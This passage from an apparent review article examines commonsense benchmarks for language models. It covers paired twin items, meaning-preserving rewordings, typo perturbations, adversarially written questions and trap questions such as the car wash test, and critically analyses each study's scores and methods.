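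The rival reading is partly right, because negation and preferences for common words explain some failures and make older models look worse than they were. But models still made many mistakes about which way a piano lies, even when the test design cancelled out the preference for a conclusion's wording.

### Pair scores for models of 2025 and 2026

Few developers publish pair scores for the older benchmarks. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists WinoGrande results for several newer models, including 87.5% for GPT-4, but these are scores on single items, many of which have no twin. Even if every item had a twin, a model scoring 87.5% could have a pair accuracy anywhere from 75% to 87.5%.

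Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested newer models on pairs built from trap questions, short everyday questions in which an obvious cue points to the wrong answer. The best-known one asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. A model may answer "drive" for that reason, or because it tends to answer "drive" regardless. The paired question tests which by changing the errand to only buying a gift card at the car wash, so that the correct answer becomes "walk".

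The CORE-100 benchmark has 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" changes the object from too heavy to carry to portable. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on each answer and the two answers were opposite. In July 2026, they asked each of ten models every question seven times.

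| | Right when the hidden condition applies | Right when it does not | Pairs right, out of 100 | Same choice in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 88 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 82 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 81 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 63 | 37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 41 | 58 |
| Individual people | 96.5% | 90% | about 87 | – |

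The last two columns use each model's most frequent answer. No person judged both versions of a scenario, so the human figure of 87 is an estimate, made by multiplying the accuracies on the two versions. By this measure, only the best of the ten models has closed the gap with humans. But the majority vote of the five raters is right on all 100 pairs by construction, and no model comes near that.

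As in 2019, models that fail a pair almost always make the same choice in both versions. This happened in 278 of the 280 pairs that the ten models failed between them. Most failures now come from excessive caution, such as driving to the car wash for a gift card, and a test made only of trap questions counts that caution as correct. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every trap question correctly and still failed 19 pairs. Asking four of the models to think step by step, list preconditions or break the goal into parts made almost no difference. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was four points.

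Li and colleagues also measured how strongly the hidden condition influences a model. For seven open models, they calculated

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

at 14 distances d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, s would be negative at every distance for the car wash. Instead, the two curves had nearly the same shape, and the one for the car wash was lower by a roughly constant amount:

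s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

For Qwen3-32B, the score s at 10 metres was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. Changing the trip's purpose from coffee to the car wash correctly shifted the score towards driving, but not far enough, and the score first favoured driving to the car wash at two kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance because its initial preference for walking was small. Its score for coffee at 10 metres was only 0.9, so a shift of about the same size as Qwen's made it negative.

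For one kind of question, these curves show how much a hidden condition affects a model's answer, which pair scores can only suggest. The condition pushed all seven models toward the right answer, but six still recommended walking to the car wash because the short distance affected their answers more than the need to bring the car.

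## Rewordings that should leave the answer the same

A model that understands a question should keep its answer when somebody rewords the question without changing its meaning. Researchers test this by altering benchmark items in ways that leave the official answer as it was. Their main measure, besides accuracy, is stability:

S = (altered items on which the model keeps its original choice) / (all altered items)

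For items with two options, this is the same as the consistency measure for twin items, except that the model should keep its choice instead of switching. Stability means little without accuracy, because a model that always picks the first noun is perfectly stable but right about half the time.

As with twins, a model's bias towards particular words can affect its answer more than the meaning does. A rewording can change that bias enough to make the model switch to the distractor, even though the meaning still pushes it towards the official answer.

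### Changes that may also make an item harder

The standing objection to these tests is that a new wording can make an item ambiguous or harder for people too. If it does, a model's lower score is not evidence of a weakness specific to models. The objection is more serious for some kinds of change than for others.

| Change | Example | What may get harder for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "grabs the pole" becomes "grasps the metal rod" | A near-synonym may fit the official answer less well |
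| Irrelevant addition | A clause about where somebody met Sid | There is more to remember, and perhaps another person "he" could mean |
| Spelling noise | "explains" becomes "expkains" | The reader has to work out the intended word |
| Change of format | "What happens next?" becomes "What happened before?" | The task itself is different |

A careful paraphrase comes closest to preserving difficulty. Automatic paraphrases are riskier, and some of the near-synonyms in the attacks by Branco and colleagues may have changed the meaning. Changing the format preserves difficulty only by luck. The only way to be sure the difficulty hasn't changed is to test people on the altered items.

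### Seven versions of the Winograd sentences

In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) altered each of the 285 Winograd sentences, mostly by hand, in up to seven ways that should leave the answer the same. For example, one version of "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him" replaced the men with Lucy and Emma, and another changed "explained" to "is explaining". Other versions used the passive voice, made singular nouns plural, inserted an adverb, substituted synonyms or new names, or added a relative clause. Three native English speakers answered each version, and their majority vote counted as the human answer.

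| | Accuracy, original | Average drop | Stability | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 61.8% | 1.3 | 81.4% | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| XLNet-large | 64.6% | 2.8 | 75.0% | 13.9% | 11.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.8% | 5.2 | 79.3% | 13.0% | 7.8% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on WinoGrande | 88.4% | 1.1 | 95.2% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| People | 97.9% | 3.8 | 94.3% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others. With two options, every changed answer goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the two shares add up to 1 − S and their difference is the drop in accuracy.

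The drop in accuracy alone is a poor measure of robustness, because it was smaller for BERT than for people even though BERT changed nearly a fifth of its answers. BERT started only 12 points above guessing, and its accuracy fell little because almost as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong. RoBERTa lost about 19% of the answers it had originally got right, while people lost about 5%. Some versions were plainly harder for everyone, so without the human scores a reader could easily blame the models for the whole drop.

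People had the most trouble with added relative clauses (91.2% correct) and the passive voice (92.3%), and hardly any with a change of tense (96.8%) or with new names and synonyms (96.1%). Some of the added clauses are awkward. One, "Sid, which we had seen on the discussion panel with Chris", uses the wrong pronoun and brings in a third man. The untrained models had more trouble with changes to individual words. When the names changed gender, RoBERTa's answer stayed the same in only 61% of sentences, compared with 93% for people. With synonyms or new names, the figures were 69% and 96%.

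Abdou and colleagues also had three linguistics students check for ambiguity in the 99 altered sentences that a majority of workers had got wrong. The students judged only 10 too ambiguous to answer and chose the official answer in 67 of the other 89, so most of the workers' mistakes were probably lapses of attention. Sentences with relative clauses were again the exception, as even the students missed the official answer in 11 of the 24 they considered clear.

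This comparison favours people in two ways. The human answers were majority votes of three workers, which are steadier than one person's answers, and all three agreed on only about 82% of the sentences. The untrained models were scored by averaging the probabilities of the pieces that make up each noun, so a new name that is rarer or split into more pieces can change the score for reasons unrelated to the story. But these details are unlikely to explain a 32-point gap on gender.

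After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa was as stable as people when questions were reworded. About 2,500 training items produced most of the improvement. The model remained weakest on passives and relative clauses, which occur in only about 5% and 6.5% of the WinoGrande training items. Abdou and colleagues leave open whether such training improves reasoning, since people were stable without it. The trained model also used a different scoring method, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

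### Paraphrases of WinoGrande

*WinoWhat* tested newer models with a more thorough rewording. It rewrote the WinoGrande validation items so that the blank comes at the end. For example, the item about Robert, who woke at 9:00 and had less time than Samuel, could end "so the one with less time was _". Five language models proposed versions of each sentence, and the researchers picked the best one and corrected 433 by hand. They removed 82 items because the original broke the rules for Winograd schemas or had other faults such as bad grammar.

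GPT-4o then sorted the items by whether they require physical, social, numerical, temporal or spatial knowledge. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 items, and 83% of those labels matched GPT-4o's. The table gives the overall scores of two model families and the drop, in percentage points, for three kinds of knowledge.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Drop | Physical | Social | Numerical |
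|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7B | 69% | 58% | 11 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| LLaMA 2, 13B | 72% | 62% | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| LLaMA 2, 70B | 78% | 70% | 8 | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 68% | 59% | 9 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 74% | 68% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 66% | 56% | 10 | 15 | 6 | 18 |

A third family, Meta's older OPT models, also did significantly worse on the paraphrases. No kind of knowledge stands out as the cause. The drop on numerical items ranges from 1 to 18 points, but most items test physical or social knowledge, so the numerical scores come from few items and vary more by chance.

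The researchers conclude that WinoGrande overestimates the models' reasoning. The difficulty with this conclusion is that they changed the scoring along with the wording. On the original items, they inserted each noun in the blank and compared the probabilities of the words *after* it. On the paraphrases, where nothing follows the blank, they compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves. Leaving aside the change in word order, Bayes' rule relates the two:

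log P(Robert | rest) − log P(Samuel | rest) = [log P(rest | Robert) − log P(rest | Samuel)] + [log P(Robert) − log P(Samuel)]

The original method uses only the first bracket. The new one adds the second, which is the model's general preference for one name over the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the meaning favours Robert, the correct answer, by 0.5, but the model prefers the name Samuel by 0.8. The model is then right under the old method and wrong under the new one, even though its knowledge of the situation is the same.

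*WinoWhat* favors the new method because it measures the choice of noun directly, whereas the old one can reward a continuation that merely sounds natural. That is reasonable, but it means the drop of 6 to 11 points is not purely an effect of paraphrasing. The set-up can make a large difference. Gemma 2 27B's developers had reported 83.7% on WinoGrande, almost 18 points more than *WinoWhat* measured on the original wording.

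Three annotators checked a sample of 100 paraphrases. All three accepted 85% of them, and at least two accepted 97%. They judged only whether each sentence was grammatical and had its blank at the end, so the check rules out badly broken sentences but doesn't show how often people would choose the official answer.

### Whether the models had seen the originals

A model might do better on the original wording because that wording was in its training text. Researchers call it contamination when the training text contains test items or information about them, and in the worst case the official answers too. They usually check for it by searching the training text for long runs of words that also occur in an item. GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for runs of 13 words. The search requires access to the training text, which many companies withhold, and it can miss reworded copies.

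The original Winograd sentences have been online for years. *WinoWhat* cites counts that found about 30% of them in The Pile and 58.2% in RedPajama, two public collections of training text. Much less of WinoGrande appears to have leaked. Its builders never published the official answers to the test items, and an earlier search found only 1.1% of the validation items online, or about 14 of 1,267. Even if a model had answered all 14 correctly from memory and could only guess at their paraphrases, its score would fall by about half a percentage point.

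The researchers also tested memorisation more directly. They paraphrased a set of Winograd sentences, many of which are known to be in training text, and a set of WinoGrande test items, which the models had probably never seen. If memorisation caused the drop, the drop should be much larger on the Winograd sentences. They found that memorisation had minimal effect. This result and the low count for the validation items make contamination an unlikely explanation for the drop on WinoGrande, but it could still explain high scores on the Winograd sentences.

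### Paraphrases on a larger scale

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five new versions of each of nearly 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, including 15,011 from HellaSwag. They left the answer options and their order unchanged. Across 34 models, accuracy fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

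The researchers told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally, which may have caused some of the damage on HellaSwag. Many HellaSwag contexts stop mid-sentence, and once GPT-4o mini has finished the sentence, even the official ending may no longer fit.

The stable ranking suggests that a benchmark's fixed wording inflates most models' scores by similar amounts, so the scores are still useful for comparing models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether paraphrased or filtered versions better predict performance on other tasks. *RoParQ* (2025), which includes paraphrased questions from CommonsenseQA, found that larger models were typically more robust but not fully consistent. Training on paraphrases made small models nearly as consistent as much larger ones.

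### One scene in seven forms

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) went well beyond paraphrase in *HellaSwag-Pro*, making seven variants of each of 1,600 English and Chinese questions, 11,200 in all. The English questions came from HellaSwag, and the Chinese ones were new. The researchers replaced easy distractors in the Chinese questions until the two languages were about equally hard for the models. They used Qwen-Max, a Chinese language model, to draft the variants, and human annotators rejected more than half of the drafts.

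In one original item, a lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole. The official answer is that she stands and lifts the weight over her head. Its variants are:

| Variant | What the model must do | Official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Continue the same scene in other words | She rises and hoists the barbell |
| Reversal | Say what came before the lift | She walked to a barbell and grabbed the pole |
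| Cause | Say why she lifts it | She is exercising |
| Ordering | Put three shuffled sentences in order | Walks, bends down, lifts |
| New scenario | Continue after she decides not to lift | She "swings and lands in her arms" |
| Negation | Say what she will *not* do | She "swings and lands in her arms" |
| Missing answer | Continue after she postpones her workout | None of the other options |

Only the restatement is a rewording. Reversal, cause and ordering ask a different question about the scene, and the new scenario and the missing answer change what happens in it. Li, Li and colleagues argue that a model with real knowledge of the scene should manage all seven. That may be true, but a model could also fail because the task is new. The official answer to the new-scenario item is also dubious. It has someone swing and land in her own arms, which is impossible, and a distractor in which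 she pulls the barbell forward makes more sense.

Three people answered 400 of the questions: 50 originals and their variants. The last column of the next table is the product of the first two, which is what the "both right" figure would be if success on the original and on the variant were independent.

| | Original | Variants | Both right | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
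| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 90.2% | 73.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 71.4% | 51.3% | 37.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 69.1% | 45.0% | 31.7% | 31.1% |

People found the variants no harder than the originals, so general difficulty does not explain the models' drop of 14 to 24 points. The sample is small, though, with 50 questions for each kind of variant.

The last two columns are nearly equal for every model, so a model that got the original right was hardly more likely than usual to get the variant right. If models failed because they didn't know enough about barbells, they would tend to fail both questions, and "both right" would be clearly higher than the product. It isn't, so the form of the question probably matters more than the scene.

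Restatement caused little difficulty, but average accuracy on negation was 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The open models answered by picking the most probable option, and "the lady will not" is more likely to precede an ordinary action than an absurd one. This method therefore leads to the wrong answer on these items, even if the model has learned what people do with barbells.

The open models averaged 44.8% on the variants when Li and colleagues scored the options directly, and 37.6% when the models had to reason in English first. Adding three worked examples to the reasoning prompt raised the average to 65.5%. Three examples are too few to teach a model much about everyday life, so they may have helped by showing it how to interpret an unusual question.

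### Typing errors and filler words

The most trivial change is a typing error. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one word in ten in items from PIQA, HellaSwag and two other benchmarks, either replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, they also made versions with fillers such as "um" and "you know" instead of typos.

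| | PIQA: clean | wrong key | swapped | filler | HellaSwag: clean | wrong key | swapped | filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 55% | 54% | 70% | 41% | 35% | 34% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 76% | 59% | 63% | 75% | 49% | 37% | 35% | 49% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 84% | 67% | 65% | 83% | 69% | 51% | 47% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 89% | 73% | 72% | 88% | 86% | 69% | 71% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 95% | 79% | 88% | – | 83% | 77% | 86% | – |
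| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 91% | 83% | 90% | – | 86% | 63% | 78% | – |

Fillers had almost no effect, so extra words alone are not the problem. Wrong keys lowered the scores of the four small models by between 7 and 19 points. GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 16 points on PIQA and 6 on HellaSwag, so a stronger model shares some of this weakness. Swapped letters affected it less, lowering its PIQA score by 7 points and leaving its HellaSwag score unchanged.

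Zhu and colleagues report that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile. Averaged over all four benchmarks, wrong keys lowered its score by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. But reasoning had opposite effects on the two commonsense benchmarks, increasing the loss from 6 to 23 points on HellaSwag and halving it from 16 to 8 on PIQA. Each GPT-5.4 score comes from only 100 items and has a standard error of about three to five points. The loss of 23 points is too large to be due to chance, but the evidence for a general effect of reasoning is weak.

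Typing errors affect a model's answers because misspelled words break into unusual tokens. Among items that the small models had originally answered correctly, those whose words split into more pieces were more likely to be answered wrongly after the change, even when the researchers allowed for the extra length. A model may therefore have learned the everyday fact but processed the misspelled question incorrectly.

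The study did not test its assumption that people can easily read past such errors. This is plausible for "expkains", but one wrong key also turns "pot" into "pit", and the two options of a PIQA item may differ by a single word. Correcting the spelling first does not reliably restore the scores. On the two other benchmarks, which test reading and arithmetic, a spell-checker recovered 30% and 13% of what Llama 3.1 had lost to wrong keys. With swapped letters, it made the scores worse because it sometimes replaced a misspelled word with the wrong word.

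## Questions written to defeat a particular model

Paraphrases and twins start from existing items, so they can only probe weaknesses that those items touch. To find others, benchmark builders have people write new questions while a model answers them, a method known as writing with a model in the loop. An author proposes a question, sees the model's answer at once, and earns a reward if the model is wrong and other people confirm the author's answer. Without that confirmation, an author could beat the model by writing nonsense. The model has to be wrong because authors would otherwise write mostly questions that it can easily answer.

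### CODAH

For *CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019), students at Northwestern University, mostly in computer science, wrote questions meant to defeat BERT-base, which had been trained on SWAG and scored 80.7% on it. The questions follow SWAG's format, with an opening sentence and four possible endings. In one, a man on a first date wants to break the ice. The official answer is that he makes a corny joke, and one of the wrong endings is that he throws the ice at the wall.

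Students got extra course credit for each valid question that this model answered incorrectly, and the same amount again if a model trained on other submissions also got it wrong. The second reward discouraged them from all using the same trick, because a model could learn it from the other submissions.

Chen and colleagues read all 4,149 submissions and removed duplicates, questions with errors and questions without a single sensible answer. They kept the other 2,801 whether or not the adversary model had answered them correctly. If they had kept only the questions it got wrong, its score would have been zero by construction.

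| Trained on | BERT-large | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG only | 41.3% | 38.1% |
| CODAH only | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| SWAG, then CODAH | 69.5% | 65.5% |
| CODAH, endings only | 52.2% | 53.4% |
| *People* | *95.3%* | *95.3%* |

BERT-large scored 84.2% on SWAG, so its 41.3% on CODAH fits the other evidence that it had mostly learned SWAG's patterns. But CODAH's small size explains much of the remaining gap between models and people. When BERT was trained on an equally small sample of SWAG, it scored 75.2% on SWAG, about eight points more than on CODAH, while the difference for GPT was only one point.

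Human authors also left clues in the endings. Without the question, BERT keeps 64% of its accuracy and GPT keeps 76%. Some wrong endings are absurd whatever the question, such as one in which a man calls his mother to tell her he doesn't have his phone. Chen and colleagues argue that recognising such an ending is part of common sense.

### CommonsenseQA 2.0

Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022), in *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, turned the method into a game for crowd workers. The game shows a player two phrases, such as "playing card" and "is capable of". The player writes a yes/no question or a statement, for example that a playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese. RoBERTa-large answers, the player marks the answer right or wrong, and other players later judge the question without seeing the author's verdict. The points are:

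- 5 for beating the model, plus 4 for each of the two phrases used
- 3 if the model is right
- minus 3 if the quality check discards the question
- minus 2 if the final answer differs from the player's own

A player who uses both phrases and beats the model earns 13 points, and keeps 10 of them even if the quality check later discards the question. A clear question that the model gets right earns only 3, so the points alone favour doubtful questions. The builders limited this by excluding anyone who had 30% or more of their questions discarded. They also began sending players daily notices about rejected questions. Players and checkers then agreed more often, but the questions also became easier for models, which suggests that some of the earlier difficulty came from questions on which people disagreed.

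The builders retrained RoBERTa five times during the game so that players could not keep exploiting the same weakness. Two larger models, T5 and UNICORN, were not used in the game, but their accuracy fell from 74% to 66% on the questions that players wrote as RoBERTa improved, so the players had evidently found weaknesses that other models shared.

Players wrote 144,682 questions, and the builders selected 14,343 for the final set. Although 2,537 people took part, 55 wrote more than 85% of the selected questions, so the set reflects the habits of a fairly small group.

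| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, five examples in the prompt | 52.9% |
| T5-large, trained | 54.6% |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, trained | 67.8% |
| UNICORN, 11 billion parameters, trained | 70.2% |
| One person | 90.3% |
| Majority vote of several people | 94.1% |

Guessing gives about 50%, so GPT-3 did barely better than chance. To test whether the models were missing facts, Talmor and colleagues also added Google search results to each question. About a quarter of a sample of questions needed little-known facts, such as that male seahorses give birth. With five search results, UNICORN's score on these questions rose from 61% to 83%. On questions that compare sizes, such as whether the outer layer of an onion is larger than the inner ones, it rose only from 63% to 65%. Many of the failures on little-known facts were therefore due to missing knowledge, but most people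 wouldn't call that knowledge common sense.

To check consistency, the builders took 60 questions and wrote four or five variations of each, for example on whether a bird has wings, three wings or only one wing. UNICORN answered 68.8% of the questions correctly, but it got every question right in only 18.3% of the groups. Independent answers at the same accuracy would get about 12% of groups entirely right, so a correct answer to one question only weakly predicted correct answers to the others in its group.

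Later progress is hard to follow. The highest score in Wizwand's *Commonsense Question Answering on CSQA2 (test)*, a list of published scores that runs to May 2023, is 70.1%. Researchers still use the questions, for example in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026).

### The car wash question

The best-known trap question came from a social media post. As Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, a Mastodon user told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral about wanting to wash a car, then asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking. The post appeared on 15 February 2026 and soon drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News.

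Four days later, Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service, published a larger test. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that only 11 of the 53 chose driving when asked once. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 15 sometimes, and 33 never. Of these 530 replies, 106 (20%) were correct.

The five reliable models were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The last is older and smaller than many of the models that failed, including GPT-5.2, which never got the question right. One question is a poor basis for ranking models, partly because a model that tends to answer "drive" anyway gets a perfect score. Perplexity's Sonar model answered correctly on the single run, but the reason it gave was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them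 pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats, it gave the same reason but recommended walking every time.

Opper also had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better. Many who chose walking were probably answering in a hurry. Li and colleagues' trained, paid raters did much better on different trap questions, those in CORE-100, but their ratings had also helped to select those questions.

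### Changing the instructions around the question

Jo tested whether different instructions would lead Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the right answer, using a distance of 100 metres and 20 trials for each set of instructions.

| Instructions | Chose driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| Adviser, with a four-step way of reasoning | 85% |
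| Adviser, with the facts and the four steps | 95% |
| All of these, with further background on the situation | 100% |

The four steps are to state the situation, the task, the action and the result. In all 17 correct replies to the steps alone, the task line was mainly about getting the car to the car wash. In the three wrong replies, it was about the person. Stating that the car has to get there affects every word the model predicts afterward. This could plausibly explain the correct answers, but a reply that describes the task correctly may already have been more likely to end correctly.

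Even when given the fact that the car was parked in the user's driveway, the model recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials. After wrong answers, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. With no special instructions, the model then corrected itself in 95% of trials. Jo acknowledges that the question is leading, but a model that could not connect washing a car with having it at the car wash would have had trouble using the hint. In about a tenth of the failures, the reply included the requirement that the car be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

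The improvement did not hold in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the adviser role and the four steps, and it was right in all 100 trials. Jo then tested the same steps inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a product that coaches people for job interviews. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six with another. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." but then worked through the steps and correctly explained that the car had to be there.

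Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. That one reply fits the explanation well, but the long prompt also included a job candidate role and many other rules, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of answering first.

### BrainBench

One question can't show how widespread a weakness is. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a different kind of trap. In one category, the user proposes to fix a broken device by using that same device, for example by googling what to do about a dead internet connection. In another, the object has to travel with the user, as in the car wash question. SimpleBench (2024) has a similar aim but sorts its questions into the broader categories of spatial, temporal and social reasoning.

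Tang tested four Claude and four GPT models. Another language model graded the replies.

| Model | Correct replies | Questions right in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |

The two hardest categories, which averaged 40%, were the car wash type and questions about what someone can see from a particular place. On the car wash type, GPT-4o scored zero and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73%. Questions about exponential growth were the easiest, at 95%, perhaps because the classic examples are common in training text.

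The paper states that each model answered every question ten times, but its totals are out of 300, which means three runs of 100 questions. The category scores also fit three runs. A score of 73% in a five-question category matches 11 correct answers out of 15, but it would be impossible with ten runs, because 50 answers can only give multiples of 2%.

This matters for the paper's claims about extended thinking, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Thinking raised the overall scores by about three points, or nine to ten more correct replies out of 300. Tang also reports that it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions about simple physics, and suggests that the model overthinks them. But that drop amounts to four fewer correct replies out of 15, on five questions, and with 20 categories, a drop that size could have appeared in one of them by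 chance.

BrainBench has no formal human baseline, even though Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people. Some of the official answers are debatable. In one question, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the user asks whether to walk or sail there. The official answer is to sail, but a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail. All eight models failed the same three questions in every run, and without human answers nobody can tell whether those questions are hard or faulty.

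### How SaliTrap's builders selected its items

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes SaliTrap, the largest set of trap questions, with 1,145 items. Unlike the car wash question, these items ask for a plan or a calculation that rests on something impossible, and the only correct reply is to point this out and not carry out the request.

| Kind of trap | Items | Example |
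|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel |
| Wrong environment | 164 | Navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field |
| Time or biology | 301 | Studying the day after tomorrow to raise the score of a past exam |
| Wrong kind of object | 485 | Paying a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park |

The items are full of numbers that seem to call for calculation. For example, the funnel item gives the distance, load per trip, worker's walking pace and price per trip, and asks how many trips are needed and what they will cost.

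Experts wrote a small set of initial scenarios, and language models expanded them into many more. Each candidate item then went through a loop:

1. Three automatic checks ask whether the impossibility is still there, whether a model could answer without addressing it, and whether the question sounds natural.
2. One of four "solver" models answers the item: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.
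3. A judge model decides whether the reply fell into the trap.
4. If the solver failed and the wording is natural, the item qualifies. If the solver saw through the trap, another model rewrites the item to hide it better, and the item returns to step 1.

Qualifying items had to pass a retest of five more runs. The builders then kept up to five versions of each scenario, favouring those that caused the worst failures.

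All four solvers are also among the 12 models in the final evaluation, so the selection lowered their scores. If, for example, a quarter of the items had qualified because Claude Opus 4.7 failed them, and it failed all of those again, its overall score of 54.8% would mean that it avoided the trap in about 73% of the other items. The true share of items that qualified this way is unknown. Claude Opus 4.7 was also the main judge during construction and rewrote items. Wu and colleagues say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

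### What the twelve models did

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, eight of which avoided the trap in fewer than 30% of items. Wu and colleagues also count a reply as a failure if it points out the impossibility but does the calculation anyway, or if it mentions the problem only after working through the numbers, so a failing reply may still have noticed the problem.

| Model | Objects and stops | Objects early, then complies | Objects late | Mentions the problem at all |
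|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 11.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 10.1% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 10.9% | 62% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 7.0% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 17.4% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 9.3% | 57% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 12.0% | 45% |

The last two columns follow from two published figures: the share of all replies that object early and comply, and the share that such replies make up of all failures that mention the problem. (The published "hard fail" rates seem to include late objections, because the shares would otherwise add up to more than 100%.)

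GLM-5.1 mentions the problem about as often as Claude Opus 4.7, but its official score is half as high because it usually does what the user asked anyway. It is debatable whether that is a failure of common sense, since a reply that explains that the supermarket won't take the tokens and then gives the total may still be useful. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best pair score on CORE-100, where a model only has to choose between two actions, but it came tenth of 12 on SaliTrap. So the SaliTrap ranking seems to depend heavily on how readily a model refuses a request.

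Wu and colleagues also report that models avoid the trap less often in items with more numbers, and more often object late. The trend has the same direction in all four kinds of trap. They illustrate it with a formula for the probability that a model objects to an item with m irrelevant numbers:

P(objects) = σ(μ − λ₁ − λ₂ − … − λ_m), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

μ is the strength of the evidence for the trap, and each λ is the pull of one number. With invented values of μ = 1 and λ = 0.2 for every number, the probability is 0.73 without any numbers and 0.45 with six. The predicted decline follows from the assumption that no λ is negative, so it is not evidence for the explanation.

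The measured trend compares different items, which may also differ in length or in how well the rewriting hid the trap. To test whether the numbers themselves lower accuracy, researchers would have to compare the same item with and without them. The closest controlled evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who ran a broader test of 14 models on 500 prompts before they built CORE-100. For 19 scenarios, they wrote versions with a strong, medium and weak misleading cue. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one, so the strength of a misleading cue does seem to affect the answers.

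### Whether the models had the knowledge and failed to apply it

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but that the task's framing suppresses it. To test this, they took cases in which one of four models had objected early and then complied, and asked about the same items in three other ways. The first prompt warned that the task might rest on something impossible. The second said that it did and asked the model to find the flaw. The third left out the story and its numbers and asked only whether a bare statement of the trap was realistic. The table gives the share of these failures that became full passes.

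| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Trap revealed | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Story removed | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

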